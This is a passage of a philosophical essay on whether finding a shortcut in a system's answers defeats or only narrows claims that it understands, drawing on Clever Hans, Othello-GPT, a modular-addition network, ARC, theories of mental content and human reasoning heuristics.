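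With shortcuts, this means that two people can reach different verdicts on the same system and both be right. The truck classifier still got most pictures right when a logo no longer helped it. That may be good enough for someone organising a photo library to say that it recognises trucks. An insurer who pays out according to the type of truck would be right to say that it doesn't. For the insurer, finding the shortcut defeats the outright claim. Both could accept the narrower claim that the classifier recognises trucks fairly well, provided it isn't relying on another hidden cue.

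Baumberger thinks such disputes look much less dramatic once everyone agrees that there is at least minimal understanding. But he adds that minimal understanding is hardly ever enough for an outright attribution. So a defender who retreats to "it understands a little" has usually given up the claim that "it understands". The threshold for an outright attribution should depend on what people intend to do with the system. They usually know that before they test it, so they should resist the temptation to lower the threshold after a bad result.

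### Fewer cases, fewer aspects or a lower degree

Suppose a pupil correctly solves a sheet of equations such as *x* + 3 = 7 and *x* + 12 = 30, and her teacher concludes that she understands equations. On the next sheet, she answers *x* − 3 = 7 with 4 instead of 10, and 3*x* = 12 with 9 instead of 4. The teacher realises that the pupil has been subtracting the first number from the last. That works whenever the equation starts with *x* and adds a number to it, as every equation on the first sheet did. It's a shortcut because she goes by the order of the numbers and ignores the plus sign, which is what makes subtraction correct.

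"She understands equations" is now too strong. The teacher might narrow it to "She understands equations in which a number is added to *x*." This claim covers more than the first sheet, including 7 = *x* + 3, where taking the first number from the last gives −4 instead of 4.

Alternatively, the teacher might narrow the claim to fewer aspects of the subject. The pupil may know what it means for a number to solve an equation without knowing how to find one that does. To check, the teacher asks her to put her answer of 4 back into *x* − 3 = 7. She gets 1, sees that it isn't 7, and says her answer must be wrong. If she can do this generally, she understands what a solution is even for equations she can't solve, so this claim isn't limited to one form of equation.

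A third possibility is that the pupil has a weak grasp of how to solve all these equations. When the teacher points to the minus sign, the pupil works out that she should add 3, because 3 was taken away. With a similar hint, she sees that she should divide in 3*x* = 12. But she is slow, can't explain it very well and goes back to her old habit two questions later. The teacher can then say that the pupil understands how to solve equations, but only to a low degree. On Hills's view, she would have some of the abilities that understanding requires and lack others.

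These claims are independent of one another. Discovering the shortcut shows that the original claim was too wide, but not which narrower claim is true. The first sheet doesn't show this either, because the shortcut explains all of it. The evidence for each narrower claim comes from the questions the teacher asked afterwards.

### Three tiers of understanding in language models

Researchers can examine a neural network's internals as well as ask it more questions. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this work to distinguish three tiers of understanding. Like Kvanvig, they think understanding consists in grasping connections. Each tier involves a different sort of connection and a different sort of internal organisation.

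The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. A feature is a direction in the space of a network's possible internal states, and the further the current state lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the corresponding thing. This feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and it responded most strongly only to that bridge. It also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

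The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. Some models also track facts that change. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Players flip the discs they trap, so a disc may change colour several times during a game. The model still reliably proposed legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had withheld from its training. Those games made up a quarter of the game tree.

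Two teams could work out what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to match a different position, for example by flipping a disc, the model responded with moves that were legal in the altered position but illegal in the actual game.

The top level is principled understanding, in which a model connects many facts through a rule. The main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training sums, and soon got all of them right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%.

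By then, it had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns *a* and *b* into the angles 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the angle goes round the circle. It combines the angles using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. It then scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

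which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. Going past 113 causes no trouble, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

But one circle isn't enough. If *k* is 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. A larger *k* separates neighbouring numbers better, but also gives high scores to some numbers far from the right answer. With *k* = 2, for example, 69 scores 0.998, although it scores almost −1 when *k* is 1. The network adds the scores for five values of *k*, and only the right answer scores high on all five.

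The researchers checked this account by ablation. They switched off the parts of the network that do this calculation to see how well it performed from memory, then switched off everything else to see how well the calculation worked alone. They repeated this during training to track how the calculation replaced memorization.

Beckmann and Queloz think that this network meets philosophers' main conditions for explanatory understanding. It uses true mathematical connections, unifies many facts and handles sums it has never seen. That seems a little generous by Hills's standard. The network can get from two numbers to their sum, but it can't explain the result or work out one of the numbers from the sum and the other number. It may have the principle of modular addition and still understand it only narrowly.

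### What a shortcut leaves intact

The tiers help explain how a shortcut can undermine one kind of understanding without affecting another. Suppose a model is asked which of two bridges is longer, and always picks the one the question mentions first. We should withdraw the claim that it compares their lengths. But its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may still work properly, and the model may even store the bridge's correct length.

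If the higher tiers build on the lower ones, as Beckmann and Queloz propose, a shortcut at a lower tier should undermine more of a model's apparent understanding. A model whose "Golden Gate Bridge" feature really responded to orange paint would associate everything it had learned about the bridge with orange things in general. How far to narrow an attribution therefore depends partly on the tier at which the shortcut operates.

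Othello-GPT is a real example of narrowing. Nanda and colleagues noticed that it seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. They suggested that simpler rules work well enough by then because few squares are still empty. The claim that the model tracks the board is therefore too broad, but the claim that it does so until near the end of the game looks fair.

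Othello is a favourable example, though, because it has only 64 squares and no hidden information. Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model could track the wider world in the same way. Large models are also harder to inspect. Researchers found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate overlapping features, but researchers still disagree about how reliably this method finds the features a model uses. Beckmann and Queloz also think that the mixture of mechanisms in large models makes these models harder to trust, even where some of the mechanisms amount to understanding.

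### Learned principles and new ones

The modular addition network stops learning when its training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call its understanding crystallized, psychologists' term for learned knowledge and practised skill. Psychologists contrast this with fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without much specific preparation. A model with fluid understanding could find a principle it hadn't learned and apply it while answering a question.

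The main test of whether a model can find new principles is ARC, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "blue squares fall until they hit a red one", and apply it to a new grid. Beckmann and Queloz write that people find these puzzles intuitive and that language models typically find them harder. Some critics conclude that the models only combine heuristics or ready-made templates. Beckmann and Queloz reply with the narrower claim that a model can be bad at finding new principles and still understand the ones it learned in training.

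Their description of the models is out of date. In results that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified in 2026, leading models solved nearly all the puzzles in the original version. This doesn't establish that the models have fluid understanding, because a score doesn't show how they solved the puzzles. They might work out each rule afresh, or they might recognise the type of puzzle from many similar ones in training, in which case their success reflects crystallized understanding. The earlier failures were no easier to interpret, since a model could also have failed by misreading the grid.

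So people can no longer use low ARC scores to show the limits of what language models understand. But the reply to the critics never depended on low scores, and it still holds for any model that does have trouble with unfamiliar principles.

### Can a narrower claim be empty?

The main objection to narrowing the attribution is that it is too easy. Every system that makes mistakes also gets some things right, so its defender can always say that it understands those things.

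Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, is an example of how silly narrowing an attribution can become. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* notes that Watson could identify Aeolic as a kind of ancient Greek but answered "Toronto" to a question about U.S. cities. Watson worked with statistical associations between words from a huge stock of text. Someone could say that it understood Greek dialects but not North American geography, though that distinction may just separate a case in which the associations gave the right answer from one in which they didn't.

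Narrowing the attribution to a lower degree of understanding has the same problem, because a claim to understand something "to some degree" is very hard to prove wrong. Baumberger's account is an especially clear example, since it lets us ascribe minimal understanding to anyone who is committed to a theory and meets just one of his other three conditions to some degree. He can reply that this does little harm because minimal understanding almost never justifies an outright attribution, but ascribing minimal understanding may then also be uninformative.

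To answer the objection, a defender needs rules about which narrower claims are allowed. One obvious rule is that we must be able to say where a claim applies without looking at which answers were right. "Sentence pairs on which BERT's overlap rule gives the right answer" fails, since nobody can pick out those pairs without knowing the right answers. "Equations in which a number is added to *x*" passes, and so does "until near the end of the game" if we specify the number of moves. The rule allows this last limit even though researchers found it by noticing where Othello-GPT had trouble, as long as they can apply it to the next game in advance.

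That rule isn't enough on its own. During its first phase, the modular addition network got all its training sums right, and the list of those sums existed before anyone tested the network. The rule would therefore let us say that the network understood the sums on the list, when it had only memorised them. So a narrower claim should also predict new successes. For example, the claim that the pupil understands equations in which a number is added to *x* predicts that she will solve *x* + 517 = 900, which wasn't on her sheet.

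But she can solve that one with her shortcut too, by subtracting the first number from the last, which correctly gives 383. A shortcut can be perfectly reliable within limits we can state in advance, so a claim can satisfy both rules without any understanding. Block's stored-reply machine would satisfy them for every conversation of up to an hour.

A more ordinary example in language models is the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared once in a text, the circuit makes "Jordan" likely to follow the next "Michael". It works for any name and even for random sequences. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts.

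A defender therefore has to add that the system must grasp some of the connections involved. This condition rules out the memorised sums and the stored conversations, but it's the hardest to apply because, in a sense, every shortcut uses a connection, such as the one between the order of the numbers and the answer, or between the radio and the cook's tears.

The best way to separate the good connections from the bad ones is probably to ask what the answer depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of views on which people who understand something grasp relations of dependence, such as causation, the most familiar kind. The cook's tears depend on the onions and would stop if she put the onions away, but not if she turned off the radio. The solution to *x* + 3 = 7 depends on the plus sign but not on which side of the equation comes first.

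Narrowing a claim can make this harder to test. To find out whether the pupil pays attention to the plus sign, the teacher would naturally change it to a minus. But the new equation falls outside the set the pupil is supposed to understand, so a defender of the attribution can say that her failure doesn't count. If the teacher keeps to equations with the same layout as those on the first sheet, the shortcut and the genuine strategy always give the same answer. This is the same problem as with the stars and moons, except that here the defender has created it by shrinking the set of cases.

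The teacher still has other ways to find out. She can write the equation backwards, as 7 = *x* + 3. She can also ask the pupil to make up an equation whose solution is 4, or to show with counters why the answer is 4. Those two tasks test the sort of abilities Hills has in mind. With a network, researchers can change its internal state, as they did with Othello-GPT. They showed that the model's choice of move depended on its picture of the board, and that the picture was usually right. The narrower claim about Othello-GPT therefore has content.

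We know less about the truck classifier. The narrower claim about it applies to pictures we can identify in advance and predicts new successes, but we still don't know whether the classifier relies on the trucks themselves. For the BERT model that Niven and Kao tested, nothing supports a narrower claim about following arguments, since its average score fell to exactly what guessing would give.

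## Clever Hans and whether the remaining ability is a lesser one or a different one

The pupil who got through a sheet of equations by subtracting may still have understood something about equations. What remained of Clever Hans's arithmetic is harder to say, because the horse kept tapping out right answers just as well after they were explained as responses to people's movements. His owner went on showing him, and visitors who knew which movements to look for still said there were none.

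Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent about four years instructing his horse Hans in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered by tapping with his right forefoot. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and name musical notes, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager and a zoo director, reported that they had found no tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the group hadn't tried to answer that question.

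The experiments that answered it took place in the courtyard that autumn. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes them in detail. Pfungst worked at the University of Berlin's Psychological Institute and befriended the horse so that he could put the questions himself.

### How the horse got his answers

Pfungst began with questions that nobody present could answer. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When they repeated the problems with both men knowing both numbers, he got 29 out of 31. With number cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if nobody had.

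So Hans was getting his answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square and had the questioner stand to one side. Hans strained and tore at his reins to see the questioner, and in some trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. Of the 102 trials, there were 35 in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and he got 2 of those right.

Von Osten had first offered smaller blinders, which stuck out at an angle and blocked only the back part of the horse's field of view. The table gives the share of correct answers with each kind of blinder.

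| Blinders | Questioner not seen | Undecided | Questioner seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6% of 35 trials | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |
| Small | 24% of 25 trials | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |

With the small blinders, it was unclear in more than a third of the trials whether Hans could see, and von Osten counted those as trials in which the horse couldn't. By that count, Hans got just over half his answers right without looking at anyone. Others made the same mistake. A general wrote in a newspaper that Hans answered correctly with his right eye covered, and another paper reported his success with blinders even after the official explanation had appeared.

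Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans swung his foot back. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. They bent forward because they wanted to watch the hoof, and their heads jerked up because their tension eased when the expected tap came. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the jerk, though their heads seldom moved more than about a millimetre.

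Two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner's jerk and the horse's foot movement to check that the jerk came first. The gap averaged 0.45 seconds over 127 measurements. Pfungst subtracted 0.15 seconds for measurement error and put the horse's reaction time at about 0.3 seconds. The timings weren't conclusive on their own, because von Osten's movements were so small that the observers placed the jerk first more than half the time in only three of his six series.

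Pfungst was convinced when he made the movements on purpose. When he merely lowered his head, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests, whether or not he had asked a question. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4, didn't move until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

The path of the hoof supported the same conclusion. If the questioner's head jerk came a little late, when the hoof was already coming down for another tap, Hans pulled it back before it touched the ground. Spectators thought he had nearly made a mistake and caught himself. Pfungst concluded that "Hans never knows in advance which tap is to be the final one."

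### What the horse could really do

Pfungst thought Hans was far better than the average person at seeing small movements. The circus manager had looked for signals as a professional and missed them. Hans responded accurately to the jerk from up to three and a half metres away, but at four to four and a half metres he got only a third of his answers right, and beyond that none. Von Osten watched and took part in most of these trials, believing they were tests of hearing.

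Pfungst also credited Hans with intense and unflagging attention. Because a horse's eyes are at the sides of its head, and the dark iris hides where they are pointing, Hans could watch the questioner without seeming to, which made the horse appear independent. An English bulldog called Kepler had earlier barked the answers to square roots for its owner, the astronomer William Huggins, but the dog stared at Huggins's face throughout, and Huggins suspected that it was reading his expression.

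The explanation of the horse's eyesight is less certain. Berlin, an eye specialist, had proposed that a common irregularity in horses' lenses enlarges the path of moving images. Pfungst examined nine living horses and the eyes of two dead ones, found no sign of the effect, and argued that it wouldn't have helped anyway. He suspected the retina or the brain instead, but admitted this was a guess. He thought the ability probably belonged to horses in general, and that Hans had developed it unusually far by doing little else for four years.

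Other horses may also rely on movement more than their riders realise. Pfungst tried spoken commands on 25 of them, removing other signals as far as possible. Many trotted at a smack of the lips or stopped at a familiar call. But one riding-school horse astonished its trainer by ignoring every command once the man holding the reins stopped making movements that might show what he wanted. The slightest movement was enough to get a response. Three cavalry horses, picked as the most intelligent in their squadron, ignored every command while walking or trotting.

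Pfungst did not think Hans drew any inferences. When Pfungst took the horse's role himself, he could often tell whether someone was thinking of 3 + 2 or 2 + 3, because the person's head gave a smaller jerk at the end of the first number. He could infer a sum from the jerks because he knew what a sum was. He thought Hans had only learned to associate seeing a movement with making one, with a carrot as the reward.

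### When a leftover ability belongs to the original one

Reading head movements is a real skill, and Hans may have been better at it than anyone in the courtyard. But it is a different ability from arithmetic, not a lesser form of it. The experiments therefore defeat the claim that Hans could do arithmetic and support the claim that he could read head movements, just as discovering the smell of the paint defeated the claim that the rats could see colours.

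The obvious reply is that this depends on how the original claim was worded. If the claim was that Hans could give right answers to sums, a narrower version survives, which is that he can do so when someone who knows the answer is standing in view within about three and a half metres. We can state that limit in advance, and the narrower claim predicts new successes, even in other subjects, where Hans did in fact do as well. With a suitable questioner he could name the notes in a chord, the day of the week and the value of a coin. The explorer Schillings, one of his questioners, was surprised to find that Hans could also count in French.

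That range is a good reason to think the skill has no particular connection with arithmetic. A horse with a weak grasp of numbers might manage 2 + 1 and fail at 17 + 26, but that wouldn't help him understand French. People had also claimed much more than that Hans gave right answers, and they should be held to what they claimed. Von Osten said Hans could think independently, and others hoped he would prove that animals have concepts.

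It can help to imagine the remaining ability perfected. If the truck classifier stopped making mistakes, it would recognise trucks perfectly, assuming it didn't rely on a hidden cue. But if Hans became perfect at what he did, he would tap whatever number the questioner expected, so he would tap 8 if the questioner believed that 3 and 4 make 8.

Von Osten used to ask Hans whether 2 times 2 wasn't 5, and Hans would tap four times. His admirers considered this one of the best proofs that he thought for himself. According to Pfungst, people who say "2 times 2 is 5" generally go on thinking of 4. When Pfungst fixed his own mind on 5, the horse tapped five times. When Pfungst gave the signals deliberately, Hans made no errors with small numbers, whichever number it was, but he was no closer to doing arithmetic.

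Hans's mistakes are also informative. At first, Pfungst found it about as hard to get Hans to tap 1 (49% correct) as to tap 7 (53%), while 2 was easy (92%). Someone learning to count would not have the most trouble with 1. The difficulty was in giving a signal so soon after the start, and it went away as the questioner practised. When Hans had to fetch a cloth of a given colour, he went to the cloth next to the right one in 73% of von Osten's 63 failed trials, because he was following the direction in which von Osten was facing. If he had been weak on colour names, he might have confused similar colours instead.

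A different method needn't mean a different ability, however. Someone who has gone deaf may follow a conversation by reading lips. Lip-reading isn't a lesser degree of hearing, so she can't hear you, but she does understand what you say, because the movements of your lips convey the words. If she is a pupil and reads the answer to a sum on her teacher's lips, she is using the same skill, but her answer gives us no reason to think that she can add, because lip-reading let her avoid the arithmetic.

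This suggests asking why the cue matches the answer. The teacher's lips show the right number only because the teacher has worked it out. Von Osten's head movements matched the answer for the same reason, and if he had added wrongly, Hans would have been wrong too. Pfungst concluded that all the higher thinking in the performance was the questioner's, much as Block attributed his machine's intelligence to its programmers. If a system depends on someone else having used the ability in question, we shouldn't credit it with a lesser degree of that ability. This covers Hans, but I doubt that it covers every replacement, since nobody had to diagnose anything to put a metal token on an X-ray.

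The experiments that defeated the attribution of arithmetic to Clever Hans only narrowed the attribution of keen senses. His admirers said his senses were remarkably sharp, and thought he could read tiny handwriting from a distance and hear von Osten's silent thoughts. He could do neither, but he could see movement extremely well. That leaves a narrower claim about his senses, of the kind the previous section described.

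The tests where nobody knew the answer are weaker evidence about what Hans might have had besides the shortcut. For four years he had earned carrots only by watching the questioner, and he probably went on watching during these tests. A horse with a slight sense of number would also have failed them if he wasn't using it. Pfungst says flatly that Hans couldn't count, but he is more cautious about animals in general. He warns against generalising from a domesticated horse that spent its life in a yard, and says that nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to test for conceptual thought.

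### Flies or small dark things

It is harder than it looks to say what Hans could do instead of arithmetic. He may have recognised an upward movement of the head, or recognised that the questioner had got the number they were waiting for, or that a carrot was due. These normally happened together, so Hans would have behaved the same way whichever he recognised.

Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly using frogs and toads as examples. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small, dark things that move past it. In toads, certain cells in the visual part of the brain fire when an earthworm crawls by and trigger the movements that catch it, but they also fire at anything else with the right shape and motion. We could say that such a detector represents prey, or small, dark, moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem,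 which a theory of representation has if it allows several contents where science and common sense expect one.

The choice affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the frog snaps at a pellet rolled past it. The frog has made an error if the detector means "food", but if it means "small, dark and moving", the detector responded correctly and the frog was unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

Many of the proposed solutions appeal to biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that use or produce it. A system's function is generally what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it to do. Proponents disagree about whether the relevant functions are those of the system that uses the representation or the one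 that produces it.

Ruth Millikan looks at the user of a representation, which she calls the consumer. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps the monkeys that hear the call survive when that predator is near. By the same reasoning, the frog's detector represents frog food, because snapping helps the frog only if it catches something nourishing.

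Karen Neander bases the detector's content on what it was selected for responding to. A frog's visual system picks out small, dark, moving things and can't respond to nourishment as such, so she takes its content to be something small, dark and moving. *How Frogs See the World* agrees with her about the frog and proposes settling the question without relying on intuition, by asking which content fits the best scientific explanation of what the frog does. That explanation involves size, darkness and motion. Millikan's content, "frog food", omits all three and isn't needed in the explanation.

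Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He allowed that an animal's own learning can give a state its function, which makes his theory easier to apply to a trained horse. In the 1980s he also proposed that an animal with a single way of detecting something may represent only the sign it relies on. If it can reach the same internal state through several signs, and can learn new ones, there is a better case that it represents the thing they all indicate.

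Neander's approach probably implies that Hans represented an upward movement. On Millikan's, what matters is when stopping benefited Hans, which was when his taps had reached the number the questioner wanted. Dretske's test gives a mixed result. Hans would also stop if the questioner raised an arm or his whole body, so he didn't depend on the head alone. But these were all upward movements that he had to see, and when blinders blocked his view he had no other way to get the answer.

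When Pfungst deliberately raised his head at the fourteenth tap, then, Hans was either deceived about what the questioner wanted or right about the head movement. The case of the frog and the pellet has the same ambiguity. Another result slightly favours the simpler description, that Hans was right about the movement. Pfungst's director, Carl Stumpf, wasn't asking the question, but he could interrupt the tapping by straightening up nearby at a moment he had chosen in advance.

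On Millikan's approach, Hans's state could mean "the right number has been reached" without his having any arithmetic. That meaning seems to be about numbers, but the state would be the same whether the right number was 7 or 14. An oven timer can likewise signal that the bread is ready without any knowledge of baking. To have even a little arithmetic, Hans would have needed states that differed according to the numbers in the question, and Pfungst found that he didn't need to hear the question at all.

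The frog also shows why a cue needn't discredit an ability. Being small, dark and moving doesn't make something nourishing, so the frog's rule is a shortcut in the sense used here, but frogs can still find food by this rough method. I think Hans's case is different because the frog's cues come from the fly itself, while Hans's came from a man who had already done the sum.

### Choosing the new attribution

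How someone describes the remaining ability depends partly on what they think mental content is. Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold roughly that a creature's thoughts are the ones it has under the best overall interpretation of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact about what it thinks. Realists think there is a further fact, and that an interpretation may fit all the behaviour and still be wrong.

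An interpretationist would compare descriptions of Hans by how well they make sense of him and predict what he'll do. "He is adding" predicts seven taps for 3 plus 4, but not that he will tap fourteen times if the questioner doesn't move until then, or that he will fail behind blinders. "He is watching for the questioner to move" predicts both mistakes, so she should adopt that description instead. She need not decide whether Hans sees that the questioner's head has gone up or that the questioner is satisfied, as long as both descriptions work equally well. She may also say that the horse and the questioner do arithmetic between them, provided she remembers that the questioner does the calculating.

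A realist would want to know what was going on in the horse and, more importantly to her, how it got there. Von Osten believed he was rewarding correct counting, but each time Hans earned a reward, he had stopped tapping when the questioner's head went up. The realist might conclude that Hans represented upward movements, or she might follow Millikan and conclude that he represented the end of the questioner's wait. She thinks one of these is correct even if no experiment on the taps can show which.

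The two views agree about the old attribution, but they would disagree if the cue had always matched the right answer. Suppose that every questioner Hans met could add and stood in plain sight, and nobody thought of blinders. An interpretationist who goes only by what the horse actually did would have no reason to stop saying that he adds. The realist would say that this was false all along. I think the realist is right, but most interpretationists could agree, because they can count what Hans *would* have done with blinders on as part of the behaviour to be interpreted.

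A related compromise is to say that we assign content because doing so is useful for our purposes. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) doubts that this position is stable. Its defenders offer it as an alternative to dualism, eliminativism (which denies that there is any mental content) and naturalism (which tries to explain content in scientific terms), but she thinks it risks turning into one of the three when challenged. Hans's case shows how this might happen. If his state is about head movements only because experimenters find it useful to say so, we can ask whether it is still about them after the experimenters have gone home. If it is, something other than their purposes makes it so, and we need to know what, but if it isn't, it was never really about anything.

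### A horse that is actually smart

The people who watched Clever Hans in the courtyard knew enough arithmetic to see that a nod has nothing to do with it, but scientists who use neural networks may not be able to tell whether a feature is relevant. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses networks that succeed on large, unwieldy data sets because they pick up features that human researchers can't readily identify. In the cases that worry him, these features carry over to other data sets and are useful for science.

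His account of how a network could do this relies on what he calls functional concept proxies, structures inside a network that sometimes give it abilities like those that concepts give a human reasoner. He defines a proxy relative to a set of tasks and a stable mental state with some content, such as a concept, that a person relies on when reasoning through those tasks. The proxy plays all the same causal roles as that state in the network's handling of the tasks, but differs from it in other respects, including that it has no connection with conscious representations.

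When a person adds 3 and 4, the concepts of three and four make different contributions, and together they lead to seven. Hans had nothing that played either role, even when he got the sum right.

Suppose a network predicts which new compounds will be magnetic, and keeps doing so on data from other laboratories, by using a feature chemists have no name for. If its ability were perfected, it would predict magnetism perfectly without anyone else having to work out the answers first, so it isn't a replacement like the horse's. But it isn't obviously a lesser version of the chemist's ability either, because the network may predict better than she does and still be of no use for explaining anything to a student. The case is more like lip-reading, in that the claim that the network can predict magnetism stands, while the claim that it understands magnetism as she does never had much support.

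Nobody can say whether the network is using a shortcut. The unnamed feature may be what makes the compounds magnetic, or it may merely accompany magnetism in every compound examined so far. Success on new data supports the first possibility but doesn't exclude the second. Looking inside the network may not help much, because the methods for finding concepts there often require researchers to specify each concept with examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. A part of the network that responds to every picture of an aeroplane might be responding to wings, which is the same problem as in the frog's case.

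An interpretationist would have good reason to say that such a network has the concept if the proxy plays the role of a concept over a wide enough range of tasks, even without a connection to consciousness. Realists would disagree among themselves. Those who tie content to function would ask which feature led training to preserve the structure, while those who think content requires consciousness would deny that the network has the concept, however well it performed.

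Boge is mainly worried about the scientists, since he describes the problem as a breach between scientific success and human understanding. A chemist can rely on the network's predictions, within the range of data where they have been checked, and still not know which features of the compounds the network uses.

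## Whether human reliance on heuristics changes the verdict

People use shortcuts too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and nobody thinks it shows that people don't understand the story. If people can make such mistakes and still be said to understand, it seems unfair to deny that machines understand because they make similar ones.

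### The parity argument

Grzankowski and colleagues argue along these lines. One of their examples is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. Psychologists don't infer that people can't judge such probabilities, only that they use a different rule of thumb in certain situations. Some failures of language models may deserve the same treatment. The argument has four steps:

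1. People often rely on heuristics, including shortcuts, and make predictable mistakes as a result.
2. We don't conclude from this alone that they understand nothing about the subject.
3. The same evidence should count in the same way for a machine, unless the two cases differ in some relevant respect.
4. So, without such a difference, reliance on a shortcut doesn't by itself show that a machine understands nothing.

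This seems right, but it gives us no reason to think that the machine understands anything. Suppose a student passes a multiple-choice chemistry exam by always picking the longest answer. She is human, but nobody who knew her method would say the exam had shown that she understood chemistry. A model's benchmark score can lose its value as evidence in the same way. And if tests have shown that a specific claim about what a model understands is false, the fact that humans also use heuristics doesn't make it true.

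The student's habit explains her entire mark, while the Moses illusion explains one wrong answer and very little else people say about the Ark. So how much the parity argument helps a machine depends on how much of the machine's success comes from shortcuts, compared with how much of ours does.

### Heuristics in human reasoning and reading

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard published the classic study of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises, and independently varied the arguments' validity and the conclusions' believability. On average over three experiments, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 10%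 when it wasn't.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an invalid argument that people often accept: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", which makes the conclusion that some students are professors. Lampinen and colleagues put the acceptance rate for invalid arguments with believable conclusions in the 1983 study at 90%, which is close to the result of that study's first experiment alone.

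On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points, and validity raised it by 32. If people had judged only by believability, validity would have made no difference, so the same data that show the heuristic are also evidence that people followed the logic to some extent. There was no such evidence for the BERT model that chose between warrants once the wording of the warrants stopped helping it.

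Erickson and Mattson first documented the Moses illusion in 1981. In their first experiment, people missed the mistake in such questions about 52% of the time, though there were only four questions. The rate fell to about 27% in a second experiment, where people judged statements instead of answering questions. Researchers check what participants know, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) gives the example of readers who don't notice the mistake when the Atlantic is called the largest ocean, but later show that they know it's the Pacific.

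Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that people often settle for an interpretation of a sentence that is merely good enough. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people correctly say that the baby played in the crib but also say that Anna dressed the baby, though the sentence means that she dressed herself. Ferreira also found that people who hear "The dog was bitten by the man" sometimes name the dog as the biter. They seem to assume that the first noun names the one acting, and that a dog is more likely to bite a man than the reverse.

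BERT's mistakes with passive sentences on HANS look similar, but the people who took that test showed no sign of relying on the overlap rule.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the way things work. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how some of them worked. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the capitals of countries, and there was little or no drop for procedures such as baking biscuits. People generally still thought they had some understanding of how a toilet works, but less than they had believed, so they narrowed the attribution of understanding to themselves rather than withdrawing it.

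### Heuristics that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating heuristics mainly as a source of mistakes. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students which city has more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio. About 62% of the American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they chose the name they knew. This works because people hear about large cities more often than small ones. Gigerenzer calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it suits its environment, and he regards using such a heuristic as a form of competence.

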